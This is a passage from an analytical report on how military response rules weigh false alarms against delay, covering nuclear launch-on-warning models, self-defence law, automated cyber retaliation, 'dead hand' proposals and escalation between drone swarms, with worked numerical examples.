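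*L* is easy to overestimate, because it should include only the damage that the reaction would prevent. An interceptor may save the whole ship, so its *L* is large. Launching nuclear missiles from their silos saves those missiles from destruction, but it doesn't stop the warheads already on their way to cities, and a state with submarines at sea can retaliate without the silo missiles. *C* is the damage from starting a nuclear war by mistake. If that is 1,000 times *L*, the threshold is 99.9%. In the earlier example, two independent sensors that agreed during a crisis made an attack only 99% likely, which would fall short of this threshold.

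Supporters of prompt launch reply that the ability to launch quickly deters attack, because an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to strike. The Congressional Research Service explains that, under US doctrine during the Cold War, deterring a massive Soviet attack required the ability to retaliate with little warning. This argument supports having the ability and letting the enemy know about it, but not using it once a warning arrives. By then, deterrence has either failed or, if the warning is false, was never tested, and launching cannot restore it.

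### What a wait is worth

Most warnings leave at least some time for a check. Suppose an alarm has a 50% chance of being real, with *C* still at 100 and *L* at 150. Suppose also that a second sensor can clear 90% of false alarms and confirm 99% of real attacks in five seconds, and that this delay adds 10 to the damage when the force responds to a real attack.

| Rule | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost if the attack is real | Expected cost |
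|---|---|---|---|
| React at once | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Never react | 0 | 150 | 75 |
| Wait five seconds, then follow the check | 10 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

The 10 in the bottom row comes from the one false alarm in ten that the check fails to clear, each causing a loss of 100. The 11.4 combines a loss of 10 from delay in 99% of real attacks with a loss of 150 in the 1% that the check misses. The loss from waiting is about a fifth of the loss from reacting at once, and it stays smaller until the delay itself causes a loss of about 89.

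That result depends on how good the check is and how uncertain the commander is beforehand, because waiting is worthwhile only when the check could change the decision. If the check cleared only 10% of false alarms, the expected loss from waiting would be 50.7, slightly more than from reacting at once. At a 95% probability of attack, the expected loss is 5 from reacting at once and about 11 from waiting.

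The risk from waiting rarely rises steadily. Waiting five of its 65 seconds adds almost no risk for the frigate. But if the crew needs 15 seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed and fire a second, the risk jumps after 50 seconds, when there is no longer time for a second shot, and again after 65, when it is too late for even the first. A good rule lets the check run until just before one of these jumps. Against the faster missile, the crew never has time for a second shot, so they can use nearly all of their seven seconds for the check.

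### Gathering evidence until a deadline

A rule with a fixed delay wastes time on easy cases, where the answer is clear after a second or two. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a more efficient method, sequential testing, during the Second World War. The tester sets an upper and a lower threshold, updates the odds after every observation, and stops as soon as the odds cross either one.

Suppose the frigate's radar looks at an object once a second. Each look matches a missile's profile 80% of the time if the object is a missile, and 20% of the time if it is harmless. Under Bayes' rule, a match multiplies the odds of an attack by four and a mismatch divides them by four. If the odds start even and the thresholds are 99 to 1 either way, the test stops when matches outnumber mismatches by four, or the reverse. It takes fewer than seven looks on average and gives the wrong answer about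 0.4% of the time. A rule that always took the same number of looks and followed the majority would need 15 to be about as accurate. The calculation assumes independent errors, but a radar that misclassifies a jet as a missile once may well do so at every look.

Wald's test has no time limit, and an ambiguous object can keep it running for a long time. With a missile on its way, the rule has to reach a decision by the deadline. The designer can find the best thresholds by working backwards. When no looks are left, there is only one threshold, the 40% from the formula, because more evidence is no longer an option. With one look left, the designer compares deciding now with taking that look and then applying the 40% threshold, and so on back to the start. If each look costs 2 when the attack is real, the thresholds are:

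| Looks left | Hold fire if the probability of attack is below | React if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 93% |
| 2 | 4% | 88% |
| 1 | 14% | 71% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% |

If the probability that an object is a missile falls between the two thresholds, the system looks again. The thresholds converge as the deadline approaches because there is less future evidence worth waiting for. At a probability of 75%, the system would look again if it had two looks left, but fire if it had only one. For a response with a very high *C*, such as a nuclear strike, the thresholds would meet near 100% instead of 40%, so if the warning were still in doubt at the deadline, the decision would be not to launch.

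### Models of accidental nuclear war

Nobody at a real warning centre knows in advance how long an alarm will take to resolve. Several researchers have therefore treated both the length of a false alarm and the time to decide as random, and asked how often the first would exceed the second. They distinguish two versions of launch on warning. One lets leaders fire when a single type of sensor reports an attack. The other, which they call launch under attack, requires reports from two types, such as satellite and radar.

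In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) found that leaders would have almost no time to tell a real attack from a false alarm unless they adopted launch on warning. They cited evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt it in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's records, they concluded that a long crisis had about an even chance of producing a false alarm serious enough to set off a nuclear strike. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) point out that the 1986 study did not estimate how likely such a crisis was.

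The estimated risk of an accidental launch depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for including every conference that officers held to evaluate a possible threat, of which there were 255 in 1983, and for assuming that the United States would retaliate automatically if one went on too long. She counted only the six alarms from 1977 to 1983 that reached a threat assessment conference, and took the rate as one a year. A president willing to launch on evidence from one type of sensor might therefore face a false alarm every year. If two types are required, both have to be wrong at the same time for at least three minutes, which is long enough to carry out a launch order. She put the chance of a second false alarm within 27 minutes of the first at 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 1 in 19,500. She concluded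 that, at one alarm a year, it would take more than 19,000 years on average for an accidental launch to occur.

That figure depends on the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. If just 1% of false alarms had a cause that affected both, a double alarm would occur about once a century. Marsh's comparison is more reliable than her total, because requiring a second type of sensor makes an accident less likely unless every serious false alarm affects both.

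Barrett and colleagues built a larger model and ran it 10,000 times with different inputs. They assumed that false alarms arrive at random and that most are short. The chance that an alarm lasts longer than the decision time *w* is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average length of an alarm, most likely 3.5 minutes. At that average, half of all alarms end within 2.4 minutes, and half of those remaining end in each further 2.4 minutes.

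At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 alarms. Their formula can be used to estimate how many would outlast the time available. If leaders had 3.25 minutes to decide, the model's most likely figure for a submarine attack on the United States under launch on warning, eight alarms would still be unresolved when time ran out. With 20 minutes, an alarm would outlast the deadline in only about one crisis in 15. The weak point is the assumed distribution of alarm lengths, which Barrett and colleagues based on mathematical reasoning, not data. If a few alarms last much longer than the formula predicts, the extra minutes will resolve fewer alarms than calculated here.

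An unresolved alarm is more dangerous during a crisis because less sensor evidence is needed to conclude that an attack is under way. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two could justify high confidence in an attack. Once intelligence reported high tension, a false alarm from one faulty sensor could therefore be enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack.

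The model's median estimate was a 0.9% chance each year that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false warning. This estimate is extremely uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. About half of the risk came from calm periods, which are less dangerous per day but last far longer. Assuming that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times lowered the median to 0.3%.

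These numbers rest on little evidence. The false-alarm rates date from 1977 to 1983, and NORAD has released none since the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues had no cases from which to estimate the chance that leaders in a crisis would launch after the most serious kind of false warning, so they treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The average is therefore 50%, which seems high given how officials behaved in the known alarms. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to put more weight on ranges and trends than on particular values. The model is more useful for comparing precautions than for predicting a war. It also covers only early-warning false alarms, which RAND, a US research institute, treats as one of three routes to inadvertent nuclear war.

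### Ways to buy time

The most direct way to lengthen the time budget is to keep weapons farther from their targets. Barrett and colleagues modelled keeping missile submarines so far from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The median risk fell by almost half when one country did this and by two-thirds when both did. Each country would need a way to verify the positions of the other's submarines, and a country that came to rely on the distance could be open to a surprise attack from close range.

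Detecting the missile from farther away has a similar effect. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres above the frigate could detect the sea-skimming missile at about 240 kilometres instead of 31, giving the crew 13 minutes against the slower version. Faster software can also save time on assessment and communication. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation can give decision-makers more time, but warn that it can also add pressure to fight at machine speed. The designer should therefore write the rule so that the seconds saved are used to check the warning rather than to fire sooner.

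Dispersing launchers, putting them under concrete or surrounding them with decoys reduces what an incoming missile can destroy, which lowers *L* in the formula, but does not slow the missile. If protection cuts *L* from 150 to 50, the threshold for reacting rises from 40% to 67%, so the 50% alarm no longer justifies immediate action. Protection may also make leaders less tempted to automate. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation.

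Leaders need protection too. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) notes that if an attack kills the president before a decision, it will be very hard to get a usable order from a successor in time. IDA, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, considers an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to the time available for a decision. It recommends settling in advance what information a president would need after a nuclear strike, and by when, so that a slower response is practical.

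A force can also take a partial step while it checks the warning. In Marsh's time, the head of Strategic Air Command could send bombers into the air to save them from destruction, but they flew to holding positions and attacked only if they received a further order. This was not possible with missiles, because nobody could call them back. In the RSIS commentary, Dennis Phua suggests asking whether a response is visible to others, is reversible, creates commitments or narrows later options. Sending up bombers is reversible but highly visible, and the other side may mistake it for the start of an attack. Switching on another radar or calling in an extra crew is usually a safer first step.

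Forces at a lower level of alert need longer to launch, for instance because crews have to reinstall parts or warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) argued that keeping hundreds of American and Russian weapons ready to fire within minutes increases the chance of a mistaken launch. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* rejects the term "hair-trigger alert" and cites Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, who said it is "not a thing". But Heritage agrees that the missiles can launch within minutes of a presidential order. Its defence is that they need such an order, which guards against an accidental launch by a crew or a machine but does less to address the danger that a president will order a launch because of a false warning.

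Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, proposed that both countries take their forces off alert part of the time and do so secretly. An attacker could then never tell when the other side was unprepared. Barrett and colleagues estimated the effect if each country did this half the time, and the results can be set beside those for moving submarines:

| Median yearly risk of a mistaken launch | Neither country | One country | Both countries |
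|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines kept far away | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Lower alert half the time | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The model assumes that no counter-attack can happen during periods off alert, and its result for lower alert follows almost directly from that assumption. The result is little help in assessing the main practical worry, that both sides might rush back to full alert in a crisis, each taking the other's haste as preparation for an attack. Barrett and colleagues add that if one side were the first to learn to detect the other's alert level, it would have more reason to strike. They want each country to keep testing whether changes in its alert level are visible.

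### When the enemy knows the delay

An enemy can plan around a fixed waiting time. If the frigate's rule is always to wait 15 seconds before striking the coast, an attacker can look for a way to destroy the ship's weapons in 10. This objection is serious because an enemy may learn the delay by watching exercises, stealing software or provoking the ship and timing its reaction.

Varying the delay at random helps to some extent. Suppose the rule picks a delay between 5 and 25 seconds, so that the average is still 15 and the five-second check always has time to finish. An attack that needs 10 seconds now succeeds 75% of the time instead of every time, but one that needs 20 seconds, which would always fail against the fixed delay, succeeds 25% of the time. Random delays may therefore deter an enemy who needs near-certainty, as a state planning to disarm a nuclear rival would, but not one who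 is willing to gamble.

A better answer is to delay only the counter-attack and let the frigate defend itself within seconds. An attacker who finishes before the delay ends gains little if the counter-attack weapons are on other ships or a submarine.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes a nuclear version of this idea called "decide under attack". The president would decide to retaliate as soon as the warning came, but would order the military to wait until a set time before striking. This would reduce the danger that an attack kills the president before anyone has given an order, and it would leave time to cancel if no warheads arrived. Cancellation would also have to work amid the damage and confusion of an attack, since an order to cancel that failed to get through would turn a false alarm into a war. Above all, the retaliatory forces have to survive the delay.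 A state whose forces could not survive it gains little from either remedy, and would do better to spend money on protecting them than on shortening the wait.

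## Choosing a response, from absorbing a first strike to striking first

When the time for checking runs out, the response rule must specify an action. Armed forces have seven broad choices, listed here roughly in order of how likely each is to start or widen a war.

| Response | Trigger and evidence needed | Cost of a false alarm | Cost if a real attack gets no such response | Can the force undo it? | How the rival may read it |
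|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride out the attack | A weapon has landed; damage reports and proof of who fired | Almost none | Does not apply: the first blow lands in any case | Yes, every other option stays open | Restraint, or weakness that invites a strike |
| Raise alert, disperse or evade | One weak warning | Fuel, fatigue, perhaps a collision | Ships too close together, crews unready | Yes, in minutes or hours | Caution, or preparation for an attack |
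| Jam or block | A hostile signal, or an object heading for the force | Lost communications, perhaps civilian ones too | Enemy weapons keep their guidance | Yes, but the rival may already have reacted | Self-protection, or the opening move of an attack |
| Intercept the incoming weapon | A track on a collision course | A wasted interceptor, or an aircraft with people aboard | A ship and its crew | Only if the crew can abort in flight | Defence, if nobody was aboard the target |
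| Fire back at the attacking platform | A confirmed attack and a firm identification of the attacker | Deaths among people who did nothing, and probably more fighting | The attacker can fire again | No | Retaliation, or an unprovoked attack |
| Counterattack widely on warning | Independent sensors that all report a large attack | A war started by mistake | Weapons lost before use | No | A first strike, if the warning was false |
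| Strike first on signs of preparation | Intelligence about a coming attack, with no launch to detect | A war of aggression | The chance to destroy weapons before launch | No | Aggression |

The damage from a false alarm grows much faster down the table than the benefit of acting, so the reaction threshold rises too.

### A flash between two fleets

Suppose two rival naval groups stop 20 kilometres apart during a crisis, each with a screen of drones in front of its ships. A drone from one group films a bright flash on the deck of an enemy destroyer 10 kilometres away. The flash could be a missile launch or the sun glinting off a window. Altmann and Sauer use this example to show how false signs of attack could lead drone swarms to start fighting. If the flash is a missile flying at 300 metres per second, it will reach the drone's own ships in 67 seconds. With the frigate's timings from the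 previous section, the crew has 38 seconds to launch an interceptor.

Two quick checks can distinguish a flame from a glint. A flame shines in every direction, but a flat window reflects the sun in a beam about half a degree wide, or roughly 100 metres across at the drone. A second drone half a kilometre to one side would therefore see a flame but not a glint from a window, though it might see one from curved metal, which scatters light more widely. The ship's radar provides the other check, because a missile would be above the radar's horizon for the whole flight and should show up within seconds.

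In an invented example, one such flash in 1,000 is a launch. The second drone reports a light 95% of the time after a launch and 2% of the time after a glint. The radar detects a fast-moving object 99% of the time after a launch and 0.1% of the time after a glint. The probability of a launch is 0.1% after the flash alone, about 5% if the second drone also reports a light, and about 98% if the radar detects an object as well.

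At 0.1%, the group should raise its alert and spread out, which has almost no downside. The drones should move sideways or back, because Altmann and Sauer also list sudden moves by the adversary among the events that can be mistaken for an attack, and fifty drones darting forward would look like such a move. Jamming can wait, because an anti-ship missile usually switches on its own radar only near the end of its flight. Jamming the destroyer's radios at once would not affect the missile and would stop the destroyer's captain from explaining the flash.

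The interceptor has a built-in check because it must be aimed at a moving object, which a flash does not provide. Once the radar is tracking a fast object on a collision course, the crew should fire before the 38 seconds are up, even if some doubt remains.

Firing at the destroyer is much harder to justify, even at a 98% probability of a launch, because the launch could still be an accident or a shot at something else. Sinking the destroyer would prevent only further shots and would not stop the missile in flight, so the rule can require a commander's approval and either a hit or a second launch before anyone fires on a ship with a crew.

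For the drones, Leys proposes a stricter rule. In his example, a missile battery's radar locks on to a swarm patrolling a disputed border, and the swarm is likely to lose 5 to 10% of its drones. The swarm may evade, but it may not fire on the missile or the launch site until the missile has exploded. The loss matters little because the swarm can keep working without some of its drones, and an explosion is better evidence than a forecast. Leys makes an exception for attacks that threaten human life. Near crewed ships, that exception could apply to almost any missile, so the rule would restrain the drones least where the two fleets are closest. Banning shots at the missile itself also seems too strict, since missiles carry no people.

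One flash cannot justify a wide counterattack on the enemy's fleet and bases. Many launches, confirmed by separate sensors, would be much stronger evidence, but a state with other ships and submarines out of range could still wait for the first impacts before responding.

A rule for striking first would have to trigger before the flash, on signs such as open launch hatches or radio silence. The enemy would show the same signs if it were preparing to defend itself, perhaps because it had seen the first group spread out. Software has already misled a government in this way. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Officials fed it mainly data that confirmed their fears, and its bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

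Different parts of the encounter call for different rows of the table. Riding out the attack is a poor rule for a crewed ship that could shoot the missile down, but a good one for the drones and for the decision to retaliate.

### What the law allows before a blow lands

The United Nations Charter bans force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this means a state must wait to be attacked. Leys sets out the main positions. The lawyer Yoram Dinstein holds that Article 51 rules out preventive force, but he would let a state intercept an attack once the enemy has committed itself in a seemingly irrevocable way. Thomas Franck thought it absurd to make a state wait for a first and perhaps decisive blow. Leys sides with most experts and the US government,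 who accept force before an attack if it meets the *Caroline* test.

The test is named after an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the border, set the steamer on fire and sent it drifting towards Niagara Falls. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later argued that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers call force that meets this test anticipatory self-defence. It corresponds to pre-emption as defined above, although the legal scholar Ashley Deeks uses "preemptive" for action at an earlier stage, when a state expects the enemy's preparations to become an attack soon.

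The dispute over imminence is about how long before an expected attack a state may use force. Webster's wording allows it only seconds or minutes before the blow. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 argued for a looser reading, because some enemies could attack without visible preparation. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts looked instead at whether the state would lose its last chance to defend itself by waiting. In the naval case, a missile in flight satisfies all of these readings, so the crew may intercept it. Dinstein would also let a pilot fire first when an enemy missile radar locks on to the aircraft. Open launch hatches would fail his test and probably Webster's, but might pass the looser ones.

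A machine's estimate can never satisfy the legal test for self-defence by itself. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice put the burden of proving an attack on the state that claims self-defence. It also treated necessity as an objective question, not one left to the state's discretion. Leys finds little support in law for a plea of mistaken but reasonable self-defence, so a state that fired because of a glint would be responsible for the shot, even if its system had estimated a 98% chance of an attack. The United States paid compensation for the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, without accepting legal liability. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed requiring states to make such payments when their autonomous weapons cause serious harm.

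Automation also makes "no moment for deliberation" easy to abuse, because a state could build a system that fires within a second and then claim it had no time to think. The sounder view is that force is not yet necessary while a useful check is still possible. The crew in the example has 38 seconds, enough for a second drone to look at the destroyer. On this view, a state that sets a shorter waiting time than the threat requires weakens its own legal case.

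Leys expects autonomous weapons to push courts further towards the objective test, because investigators can question a soldier about what she believed but not a neural network. They can examine recorded sensor data, if any survives. The Israeli Harpy drone destroys radars by diving into them, which also destroys its own recordings. Leys therefore wants a weapon to send its data to a friendly system before it fires in anticipation of an attack. This is sensible for a networked fleet but hard to do under jamming, when errors are also more likely. For weapons that lose contact altogether, he suggests a timer. After, say, 72 hours without confirmation that a war is still going on, the weapon would fire only in situations that meet the *Caroline* test.

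Some of the law on machines is unsettled. Force in self-defence must be proportionate, and Leys argues that drones may have to hold their fire if the attack threatens only them and shooting back would kill people. The *Tallinn Manual* suggests otherwise, since it treats an attack on property as a possible armed attack. Leys also doubts whether an attack that no person ordered is an "armed attack" at all, because the court has distinguished sending fighters from supplying weapons. That argument is strained, because a state that launches an armed drone has sent it on purpose, and in *Oil Platforms* the court left open whether mining a single warship could count as an armed attack.

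### Firing back at a cyberattack

A cyberattack can spread through a network in less time than a person needs to read an alert. Bob Work gave cyber and electronic warfare as examples of areas where the United States might delegate authority to machines. Much cyber defence is already automatic. Firewalls block suspicious traffic without human approval, and an administrator can restore a wrongly blocked connection.

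In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told *Wired* about MonsterMind, an NSA program for automated retaliation. He said it would scan traffic for the patterns of a foreign attack, block the attack at the point of entry, and then fire back with no human involvement. The agency has not confirmed this. The public evidence is Snowden's description, which does not establish whether the program ever went into operation or what "firing back" meant in practice.

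Snowden's main objection applies to any such system. Attackers route their traffic through other people's computers, so someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the automatic reply might hit a Russian hospital. An accurate reply depends on correctly identifying both the attack and its source. If there is a 99% chance that the attack is real and a 70% chance that the software has identified its source correctly, the reply will hit the right target only about 69% of the time. Better detection would barely help, because almost all the doubt is about the source. Snowden also objected that the program would have to monitor nearly all private communications entering the United States.

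The designer can limit automatic responses to the state's own networks. There, software can block traffic and isolate infected machines within milliseconds, much as the ship intercepts a missile. Disabling a computer abroad is more like firing at the destroyer, and the computer's owner may also be a victim of the attack. A person should have to approve that step, as well as the use of any malicious code that might spread further than intended.

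A counterattack that reached a rival's nuclear command network would be the most dangerous kind. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics from several countries. Many players who had a way into the rival's nuclear command system used it, and in one scenario 11 to 21% of the groups that had a way in launched a nuclear attack. Players risk nothing in a game, but an automatic program could cause the same intrusion without anyone choosing it.

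### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Nuclear forces have to plan for an attack that destroys both the weapons and the people authorized to order their use. Like supporters of prompt launch, supporters of automatic retaliation argue that it would deter an attack by getting missiles out of their silos before they are destroyed. They add that it would guarantee retaliation even if the president were dead or too shaken to order it.

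Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made the best-known American proposal of this kind in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They worry that the president has less and less time to decide. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

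Five years later the two described the system in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. In peacetime, a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would only remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar attack. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy so, and the software itself would then authorise the response. Several algorithms of different designs would assess the data at each step, and a person would step in if their results differed.

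The manual mode has merit. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president might face the decision without ever having practised it. A peacetime review would help with that and does not require an automatic launch.

The automatic mode is much weaker. The president would switch it on during a crisis, when a false alarm is most persuasive and sensors are under most strain. Different algorithms offer little protection if they all read the same false data, as the command posts did in 1979. If the algorithms disagree after the president has died, the system needs a person in a situation it was supposed to handle without one. A reply in War on the Rocks called an autonomous nuclear command system "a recipe for disaster" and said the two were too optimistic about future automation.

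Automatic launch would also take away political choice, because the decision would have been made years earlier. An attack might not match any scenario from the peacetime review, for example if it were a single missile, a launch by a rogue officer or a strike that a third country had disguised. Even after a real attack, a president might prefer a smaller response, or a ceasefire that saves the cities still standing. Automatic launch also could not be adjusted to take account of a message that the enemy had sent ten minutes before.

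Lowther and McGiffin also discuss three alternatives. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first if intelligence showed an attack coming. Or it could place its own missiles close to its rivals, so that they too would have little time to respond and might agree to arms control. They say their main concern is that the country address the shortage of time, whichever option it picks.

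Survivable forces are the best of these options. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on them would mean accepting many American deaths in the first strike, but automatic retaliation would not prevent those deaths either. Both policies save lives only by deterring the attack, and only automatic retaliation can start a war after a false alarm. Lowther and McGiffin's argument about the command system is stronger, since submarines that survive are of little use if no valid order reaches them. Protected communications and a clear line of successors would fix that problem without having software decide whether to retaliate.

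### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union built the closest precedent, a system called Perimeter that entered service in the 1980s. Western writers often call it Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it did nothing until someone switched it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its link to the leadership still worked. If not, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Special missiles would then have flown across the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving forces.

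Perimeter's existence is well established. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was on "combat duty", and that a former leader of those forces said in 2018 that it had been improved. Both officers had an interest in making Russia's deterrent look strong, so their public remarks are better evidence that Perimeter still exists than that it works well.

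Accounts differ on whether a person had to approve the launch. Reader Supported News describes a system that would have launched all the remaining missiles once its sensors detected an explosion, and Lowther and McGiffin's second article describes a launch after contact with the leadership was lost. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) calls the system semi-automated. The version with people in a bunker is better supported, because it comes from journalists' interviews with Soviet veterans of the project, including Colonel Valery Yarynich. The weakest claim is that Perimeter now uses artificial intelligence. Johnson's *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) attributes it only to "some media reports".

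If the bunker version is right, Perimeter is a poor precedent for the American proposal. It waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so the Soviet Union would absorb an attack before retaliating. Soviet leaders who doubted a warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if they died. Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to weapons still in the air, when the warning could be false. Moscow also did not use Perimeter as a public threat. The American specialist Bruce Blair revealed it in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, which suggests that it reassured Soviet leaders more than it frightened American ones.

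### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

The argument for deterrence through commitment comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state may be suicidal, so the other side may doubt the threat. Handing the decision to a machine removes that doubt, much as a driver in a game of chicken can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Johnson sets out this argument and warns that the machine may start a war on a false signal when no one can stop it any longer.

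Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find nuclear threats more convincing when an automatic system controls the launch. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. All participants first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon, with either Vladimir Putin or an automatic system in control of the launch. After each version, they estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it.

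The first study surveyed 800 members of the British public in 2023. The share who thought a nuclear strike more likely than not rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat, while support for defying Russia fell from 54% to 45%. The second study dropped a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. The third surveyed members of Parliament, who read both explicit versions in random order. The table shows the effect of adding automation to an explicit threat.

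| Sample | Belief that Russia would fire | Support for defying the threat | Expected risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Up 12 points | Down | Up 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Up | No clear change | Up |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear change | Down 9 points | No clear change |

The politicians put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39% whether Putin or a computer was in control, yet fewer of them would defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz speculate that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for a machine that nobody can bargain with, or may have thought that backing down from it would be easier to justify to voters. The result comes from a small group answering questions about an imaginary war.

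The experiment gave automation an advantage it would lack in practice, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove that its system was on, because it would not show an enemy its source code and would have a reason to bluff. They call the effects modest and advise NATO countries against automating launches. A journal published the study in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

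These findings offer little support for an American dead hand. The experiment tested a threat made to protect a conquest, and people have good reason to doubt such threats. Even scholars who are sceptical of nuclear threats accept that a state might well retaliate after a major attack on its own territory. Johnson adds that the desire for revenge makes such retaliation believable even when it serves no purpose. Automation therefore adds least to the threat Lowther and McGiffin want to strengthen, and would be more useful to an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend survivable forces partly because such forces reduce the temptation to automate.

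### What Biden and Xi agreed in 2024

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the leaders of the two countries had jointly taken this position. Their statement was political, with no treaty, definitions or means of verification, and Russia was not a party to it.

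The two presidents did not settle what counts as human control. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, keeping a human in the loop has meant that people check the information from the command systems and make the launch decision themselves. A president who had chosen a response months earlier and then switched on Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode could claim to have made that decision. A government with a system like Perimeter could also claim that a person decided, if an officer in a bunker had the final word. A stricter definition would require a person with authority to approve each launch after the warning arrives, and to have enough time to reject the launch.

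Even that would leave the warning outside the agreement. Software could still assess the sensor data, estimate the probability of an attack and recommend a response to a president with a few minutes to decide. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, and notes that states have not agreed on a way to hold each other to it. Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding agreement among more nuclear powers, backed by domestic law in each country, but they concede that verifying it may be impossible.

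The commitment also covers only nuclear weapons. It would not stop the two naval groups' software from firing conventional missiles in response to the flash, and the resulting battle could bring both presidents to the nuclear decision they had promised to keep in human hands.

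## Checking what happens when two sides' rules meet

A response rule that never starts a fight with a passive opponent may start one with an opponent that has its own rule, because each side can take the other's reaction as a warning of attack. When these exchanges happen at machine speed, nobody has time to step in. So after choosing a waiting time and a response, a designer still has to work out how the rule would behave against the rules a rival might be using.

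### Two swarms at close range

Altmann and Sauer's example of the misread sun glint takes place during a political crisis. Both sides believe that war could break out and have placed swarms of armed drones close together. The software has only a split second to react, may have to use its weapons or lose them, and could start a conflict that neither government wanted.

They do not spell out the rules, but a pair that would have this result is easy to write. Suppose a northern and a southern swarm hover 300 metres apart. The northern drones scatter at any sign of a launch, and fire only at drones that have fired at them. The southern drones fire if anyone shoots at them. They also fire if many enemy drones suddenly move at once, because at this range a mass attack could destroy them before they fired back.

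| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Sunlight glints off a southern drone, and the northern software classifies it as a rocket flame |
| 0.2 s | The northern drones scatter, some of them southwards |
| 0.5 s | The southern software classifies the movement as a mass attack, and the swarm fires at the nearest drones |
| 0.8 s | The shots hit |
| 1.0 s | The northern drones fire at the drones that shot at them |
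| 1.3 s | Those shots hit, and the whole southern swarm now has a real attack to answer |

Neither rule would ever produce a shot against a swarm that patrolled steadily and held its fire, but together they turn a reflection into a battle in less than two seconds. Each government would then have recordings suggesting that the other side started it, because the northern data would show a flash followed by shots, and the southern data would show a rush of drones.

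A designer can look for this problem on paper. For each action the rule allows, the designer lists the triggers it could set off in a rival's rule, then the actions that follow, until the sequence stops or returns to an earlier step. In the example, scattering counts as sudden movement, which leads to shots, which lead to more shots. Removing one step is enough to stop the sequence. The glint would not lead to shooting if the northern drones drifted back slowly, or if the southern rule allowed firing only after the other side had fired.

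However, the rival's triggers are secret. Leys quotes Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, as saying that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms. A designer can at least test the rule against a copy of itself. If a single glint starts a fight between the two copies, the rule is plainly unsafe. But the northern rule would pass that test and still end up in a battle with the southern one, so the designer also needs to test it against opposing rules that attack more readily.

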